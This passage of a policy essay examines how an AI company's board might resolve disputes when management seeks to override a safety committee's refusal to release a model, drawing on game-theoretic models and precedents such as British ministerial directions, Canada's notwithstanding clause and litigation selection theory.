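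Management can influence the result without lying. A director who read only the public version of Anthropic's August report would have felt more comfortable than one who saw the private estimate. The easiest remedy is to have both sides write the briefing, as NASA requires for a formal dissent, and to give the directors the raw test results with it. The directors would then know what the committee thinks is wrong, but they still might not be able to tell whether the committee is right.

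### A panel that reports before the board votes

Combining the board with a standing panel of experts would address that weakness. Suppose the company keeps a list of six biosecurity and AI testing experts, agreed and cleared in advance like the list of adjudicators, and three of them serve on each dispute in rotation.

- Day 0: the committee refuses the release, and management gives notice. The hold starts automatically.
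- Day 2: both sides send the panel a joint statement of the facts they agree on and their two positions.
- Days 2 to 9: the panel attacks the filters, reads the test records and questions the testers.
- Day 10: the panel sends a written finding to the directors and both sides.
- Day 12: each side may reply in writing.
- Day 14: the directors vote.

If management wins, it still gains 46 days, and a compromise of 30 days remains possible. The panel makes the process a week longer than a board vote alone, but it avoids some of the legal difficulty of letting outsiders bind a company, since the directors keep the final decision.

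To make sure the panel's finding affects the decision, the company could let it change the number of votes management needs. On a nine-member board, management might need five votes if the panel found that the filters passed the agreed tests, and six if it found that they failed. Because the threshold would depend on how the tests are worded, the two sides should settle the wording before any particular release is at stake. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

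The financial cost is small for a large developer. If each of the six experts spends two days a month keeping up with the company's models, they work 144 days a year in total. Each dispute adds 30 days, with three experts working ten days each. At an assumed fee of $4,000 a day, the panel costs $576,000 a year plus $120,000 per dispute, excluding computing and security.

The other costs are harder to price:

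- **Independence:** experts who receive a yearly fee have a reason to keep the company happy. A fixed term and no right of early dismissal would help, as would having a nonprofit employ the experts, but then someone else must fund it.
- **Secrecy:** six more people would hold information about dangerous abilities. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to public models and another in which they probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but evaluators are clearly targets.
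- **Choosing the members:** Schuett and colleagues recall that Google closed an outside advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, because of objections to some of its members.
- **Weaker internal testing:** the same paper warns that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect a board to do it. The panel should therefore check the company's tests and not replace them.

A company could save several days by drawing the panel from assessors who already work inside it. They would know the model on day 0 and might report by day 5. But employees might speak less freely to assessors whose report could delay their product, and the assessors would have to rule on people they meet every week. The company could partly avoid this by having the embedded team prepare a neutral file of test results and having other experts make the finding.

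The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the agreed attacks in place of a private panel. This would cost the company little and add skilled testers with no stake in its profits. It would also bring the government into the dispute, raising the same worries about political pressure as the White House request that The Information reported in June.

For published weights, the company could split the decision as it could under adjudication, getting a ruling on vetted access by day 14 and giving a larger panel another three months to consider publication. This would delay most of an open-weights developer's launch, but the longer review would still suit the dispute because an objection to publication does not become moot after 60 days.

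## What makes an override routine

Management will use an override routinely if it expects to gain each time. In a simple model, *p* is the chance that the deciding body sides with management, *G* is the gain from releasing on management's terms instead of the committee's, and *C* is the loss from delay, fees and reputational damage when management uses the override. Management bears *C* whether it wins or loses, so it invokes the override when *p* × *G* is greater than *C*.

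Suppose that avoiding the 60-day delay over the leaky pathogen filters is worth 100 to management, and that the drawbacks of using the override amount to 30 on the same scale. If the directors side with management in 80 percent of such disputes, the override's average benefit is 80, so management invokes it every time. If they do so in only 20 percent, the average benefit is 20, so management never invokes it. The break-even point is 30 percent, so a board that drifted from backing management in 25 percent of disputes to 35 percent could go from hearing none of them to hearing all of them.

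The shuttle waivers fit the model well. The program that wanted to fly also granted the waivers, so *p* was close to 1 and *C* was close to the effort of doing the paperwork. The US council that can overturn consumer finance rules by a two-thirds vote has never done so, which also fits, since four of its ten members could block an override. But the model leaves out the easier routes that opponents took, such as repeal by Congress. In New York, arbitration awards became rarer as the process grew to more than two years, which fits a rising *C*. But cities and unions had also learned what the panels usually awarded, and the model leaves out the other side's behavior.

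### How the committee reacts

A safety committee that can guess these numbers will adjust its demands. The table assumes every day of delay costs management the same amount.

| The committee demands | *p* | *G* | *C* | *p* × *G* | Does management invoke the override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, with a weak case | 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 80 | Yes |
| 21 days, with a weak case | 0.8 | 35 | 30 | 28 | No |
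| 60 days, with a strong case | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 20 | No |
| 120 days, with a strong case | 0.2 | 200 | 30 | 40 | Yes |

A committee that wants to avoid defeat can soften its demand from 60 days of safeguards work to 21, and management will accept. The company then has no overrides on record, but it does about a third of the work the committee thought necessary. Economists have found a similar effect in a model of central banks. If a government can dismiss a strict central banker, but only at some loss to itself, the banker gives way when the economy suffers an extreme shock.

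A committee that expects a compromise may instead inflate its demand to 120 days, hoping to settle for 60. This could work if management is willing to bargain. But the longer delay doubles what management gains by winning, so an override becomes worth trying even at a 20 percent chance of success. Directors would probably also find 120 days less reasonable, which raises *p*. After a few such disputes, they may discount every figure the committee gives them, even the sincere ones.

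### How one override makes the next cheaper

Part of *C* is damage to management's reputation, which probably shrinks with repetition. Suppose this damage starts at 20 of the 30 and halves with each override. At first, a dispute that management has a 25 percent chance of winning isn't worth taking to the directors. After one override in a stronger case, *C* falls to 20, and the same dispute is worth pursuing.

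Something like this may have happened in Canada. Under the "notwithstanding clause" of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a legislature can keep a law in force even if it violates certain rights. A government with a majority is nearly sure to win the vote, so the main restraint is the risk of political backlash. In 1988 Quebec used the clause to keep French-only outdoor signs after the Supreme Court ruled against its sign law. Politicians elsewhere condemned the move, and for nearly 30 years only one new law outside Quebec invoked the clause.

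Saskatchewan used Canada's notwithstanding clause in a 2018 law to protect the funding of non-Catholic pupils at Catholic schools, which caused relatively little controversy. By 2024, Saskatchewan, Ontario and Quebec had passed six new laws that invoked the clause, some of them bitterly contested. The political scientist Lydia Miljan concluded that governments had come to see it as a normal option, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Use of notwithstanding clause 'normalized as legitimate option' by government*. Falling embarrassment only partly explains this increase. The Supreme Court was also striking down a larger share of provincial laws, which raised *G*, and conservative provinces were in conflict with a Liberal federal government, so defying judges that government had appointed could win them votes.

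### Why counting overrides misleads

Britain has a long public record of overrides. In each government department, a senior civil servant called the accounting officer answers to Parliament for spending. If a minister's plan seems to be poor value for money, unworkable, improper or outside the department's powers, the officer must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, before carrying out the plan. The direction overrules the officer's objection. The minister is a party to the dispute and always wins, so *p* is 1 and only *C* deters ministers from overriding objections.

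The government published no directions between 2011 and 2014, according to its collection *Ministerial Directions*. Ministers may have respected their officials' objections, or officials may have stopped objecting. In 2012 Francis Maude, a minister in that government, said he had been surprised by how rarely officials asked for directions under the previous one (Slack, 2012). Four years later, the National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* found that accounting officers appeared to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, and that their incentives to protect taxpayers' money were weak compared with the daily job of satisfying ministers. No official had asked for a direction over FiReControl, a failed reorganisation of the emergency services, despite serious doubts about its value.

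High counts are also hard to interpret. Ministers issued 19 directions in 2020, up from five in 2019, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). Fourteen of the 19 concerned the pandemic. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, argues that the increase does not mean policy got worse, because governments had to move money before anyone could show it was well spent. Many overrides at an AI company might mean that management releases models despite weak safeguards, or that the committee refuses too much. Someone would have to read the refusals to find out which.

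### Why decided disputes are not a fair sample

A company can't reliably judge its committee by how often the directors overrule it. Priest and Klein (1984) explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They believed that the parties settled most lawsuits, and they argued that the cases that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes.

In one model of litigation, a case goes to trial when the plaintiff rates its own chance of winning higher than the defendant does, by enough to outweigh the costs that a settlement would save. Suppose management and the committee disagree over a 60-day delay worth 100 to each side, and asking the directors for an override costs management 30 and the committee 10. If both put management's chance of winning at 80 percent, management expects a net gain of 50 from the override and the committee expects a loss of 90. Both would prefer a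 concession worth between 50 and 90, so they should settle on a delay of between 6 and 30 days. But if the committee puts management's chance at only 30 percent, it will concede no more than 40, while management still wants at least 50, so the dispute goes to the directors. With these costs, that happens only when management's estimate of its chance is more than 40 percentage points higher than the committee's.

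Gaps that wide are most likely in close cases. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* gives an example of two people who read the same evidence slightly differently. In a case near the dividing line, one puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 percent and the other at 16 percent. The same difference in reading produces estimates of 2.2 percent and 0.1 percent when the case is far from the line.

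Safety committees at two companies can have the same override record even if one is wrong far more often. Suppose each committee refuses 100 releases over many years. At the first company, 85 refusals are plainly right, 5 are plainly excessive and 10 are close. At the second, 30 are plainly right, 60 are plainly excessive and 10 are close. Management accepts the refusals that are plainly right, and the committee withdraws those that are plainly excessive, so the directors at each company see only the ten close cases. If they overrule the committee in five of those, the two companies' records are identical.

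Klerman and Lee find strong support for the claim that decided cases are unrepresentative. When experts examined medical malpractice files, they found that only 10 percent of claims involving a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23 percent of the others. Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions, and that nothing about the underlying disputes could be inferred from win rates. These two predictions have less support. Nearly all studies find win rates other than 50 percent, and Klerman and Lee show that win rates can support some inferences, such as that the side with better information tends to win more often. Management employs the testers, so a high success rate for management might partly reflect what it knows and the committee doesn't.

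Changes over time in management's override requests and success rate are more informative than a single figure. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) assumes that the cost of suing varies more among individuals than among corporations, so the individuals who sue include many who can do so at low cost. Consistent with this, data on more than 200,000 federal lawsuits showed that cases brought by individuals went to trial more often and succeeded less. If *C*, management's cost of seeking an override, falls at an AI company, management should likewise bring weaker cases and lose more of them. If its requests increase but its success rate holds steady, the directors may have become more lenient or the committee less careful.

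### Publishing reasons and making management wait

The most obvious way to raise *C* is to publish each override with the reasons for it. Britain began doing this after a scandal over the Pergau dam in Malaysia. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the official in charge of overseas aid, objected to paying for the dam, which economists thought would cost £100 million more than necessary. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered him to proceed. Auditors revealed the order in 1993, and a court later ruled the aid unlawful. The government then decided to make such orders public and send every one to the auditors.

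Directions continued despite publicity. Slack counted 54 in the two decades to 2012, and Lankester believed they had been much rarer before, though most older ones remain secret. Officials also have a reason to object more, because a public objection protects them. The evidence does not clearly show that publication reduces the number of bad overrides, but it does support publication as a way to expose them. Delay can weaken that benefit. Durrant notes that some directions, including one on London's proposed Garden Bridge, stayed unpublished for months.

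Publishing the full reasons for overriding a safety committee on a model release could teach attackers how to get past the model's filters. When a British ministerial direction must stay confidential, the accounting officer sends it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains why it is secret and estimates when it can be published, according to a Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. An AI company could give the same information to an outside reviewer. It should also publish the number of secret overrides. In March 2026, the Treasury declined to publish the number of confidential directions (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

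A body that has been overruled can also publish its view. In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada held on 27 November 2026 that Quebec had validly used the notwithstanding clause to protect its ban on religious symbols for teachers and some other public employees, but that courts may still declare such a law inconsistent with the Charter. Lawyers interviewed in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) think this could prompt more pushback, though nobody can yet measure the effect. The ruling matters because a Canadian government can invoke the clause before any court has examined the law. A company should forbid the equivalent, which would let management override a refusal the committee had not yet written.

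A waiting period between the request and the override gives the directors time to discover what they have missed. Hurd wrote in his memoirs that he had been wrong to act so quickly over Pergau. He thought that if he had called a meeting and sent for the papers, he would have learned of an earlier link to arms sales, and perhaps of the legal problem. This is one minister's hindsight, but acting too quickly is a fairly common mistake.

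As a side effect, waiting favours the committee regardless of the merits. Ten days are worth about 17 to management in the example, so a ten-day wait could raise *C* from 30 to 47 and the break-even chance of winning from 30 to 47 percent. Management would still bring every case it was 80 percent sure of winning. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as a model that defenders need during a cyberattack, and management would then have a reason to call its releases emergencies.

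### Raising the bar and setting an expiry date

Under a rising vote threshold, the first override in a year might need five votes on a nine-member board, the second six and the third seven. With the same three-member committee and independent-minded directors as in the earlier vote count, management's chance of winning falls from 89 percent to 53 percent and then to zero, because seven votes would require a committee member's support. The six-vote threshold would not deter management, since 53 percent is still above 30 percent. The seven-vote threshold would give the committee an absolute veto for the rest of the year, however poor its reasons. Management would also save the easy first override for its most valuable release, or put several models into one request.

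There seems to be no public example of a threshold that rises with use, so the case for it rests on this kind of arithmetic. Northern Ireland offers a weak comparison, because a minister's direction there also needs the approval of the finance minister or the whole Executive. Ministers issued 69 directions between January 2020 and October 2022, compared with 36 in the previous 22 years, according to the Northern Ireland Audit Office. The pandemic accounted for 51, but the other 18 still amount to about six a year, up from fewer than two. agendaNi's *Ministerial directions* attributes some of those 18 to the lack of an agreed budget. Requiring a second approver from the same government may do little to limit directions.

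Expiry dates on overrides have a longer record. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Notwithstanding Clause*, a Canadian law's protection under the clause lapses after five years, but the legislature can renew it any number of times. By 2024, legislatures had passed 23 laws that invoked the clause, not counting Quebec's blanket use of it in the early 1980s, and had renewed such protections 49 times. Expiry forces a new vote, which is better than the shuttle program's habit of leaving waivers unexamined for a decade. But renewal can easily become a formality, and many renewals take attention away from new disputes.

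An AI company could let an override lapse after 90 days and refuse to renew it without new evidence, such as a test that the repaired filters have passed. If management had no such evidence, the company would have to withdraw the model, which would hurt customers who had built products on it. Expiry would have no effect on a model whose weights had already been published.

### Reviewing the pattern and paying for the committee

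A company could also call in an outside reviewer automatically, for example after three overrides in a year. The Pergau case is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults in a single override. But reviewers can fall behind. Durrant warned in 2020 that individual directions risked being overlooked, and 14 of Northern Ireland's directions had not yet had parliamentary scrutiny when its auditors reported. A threshold would spare reviewers from examining every override, but there is no evidence for what it should be. If it were three, management might stop at two and press the committee to soften its demands. A committee that wanted the review could refuse one more release to trigger it.

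Review can also affect how often people object. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, a think tank, suggested to Slack that tougher questioning by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee might lead officials to request more directions, to protect themselves. That would be an improvement if they had objected too rarely before. Because a reviewer who reads only the overrides would miss a safety committee that has stopped objecting, the reviewer should also examine a random sample of the releases the safety committee approved and any demands it reduced before reaching agreement.

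A committee that controlled its own budget could pay for its own experts and tests. This would help it make a better case when it is right, which lowers *p*, and give it less reason to soften its demands for fear of losing staff. As at NASA, though, the harm from dependent funding is better documented than the benefit of independent funding.

Disputes would also cost a well-funded committee less. If its cost fell from 10 to zero, a case would reach the directors once the two sides' estimates differed by 30 points instead of 40. The committee might therefore object more often and lose more often, at least at first. The directors could set its total budget for three years at a time, so that one unpopular refusal would not immediately cost it money, but a board tired of refusals could still cut the next budget.
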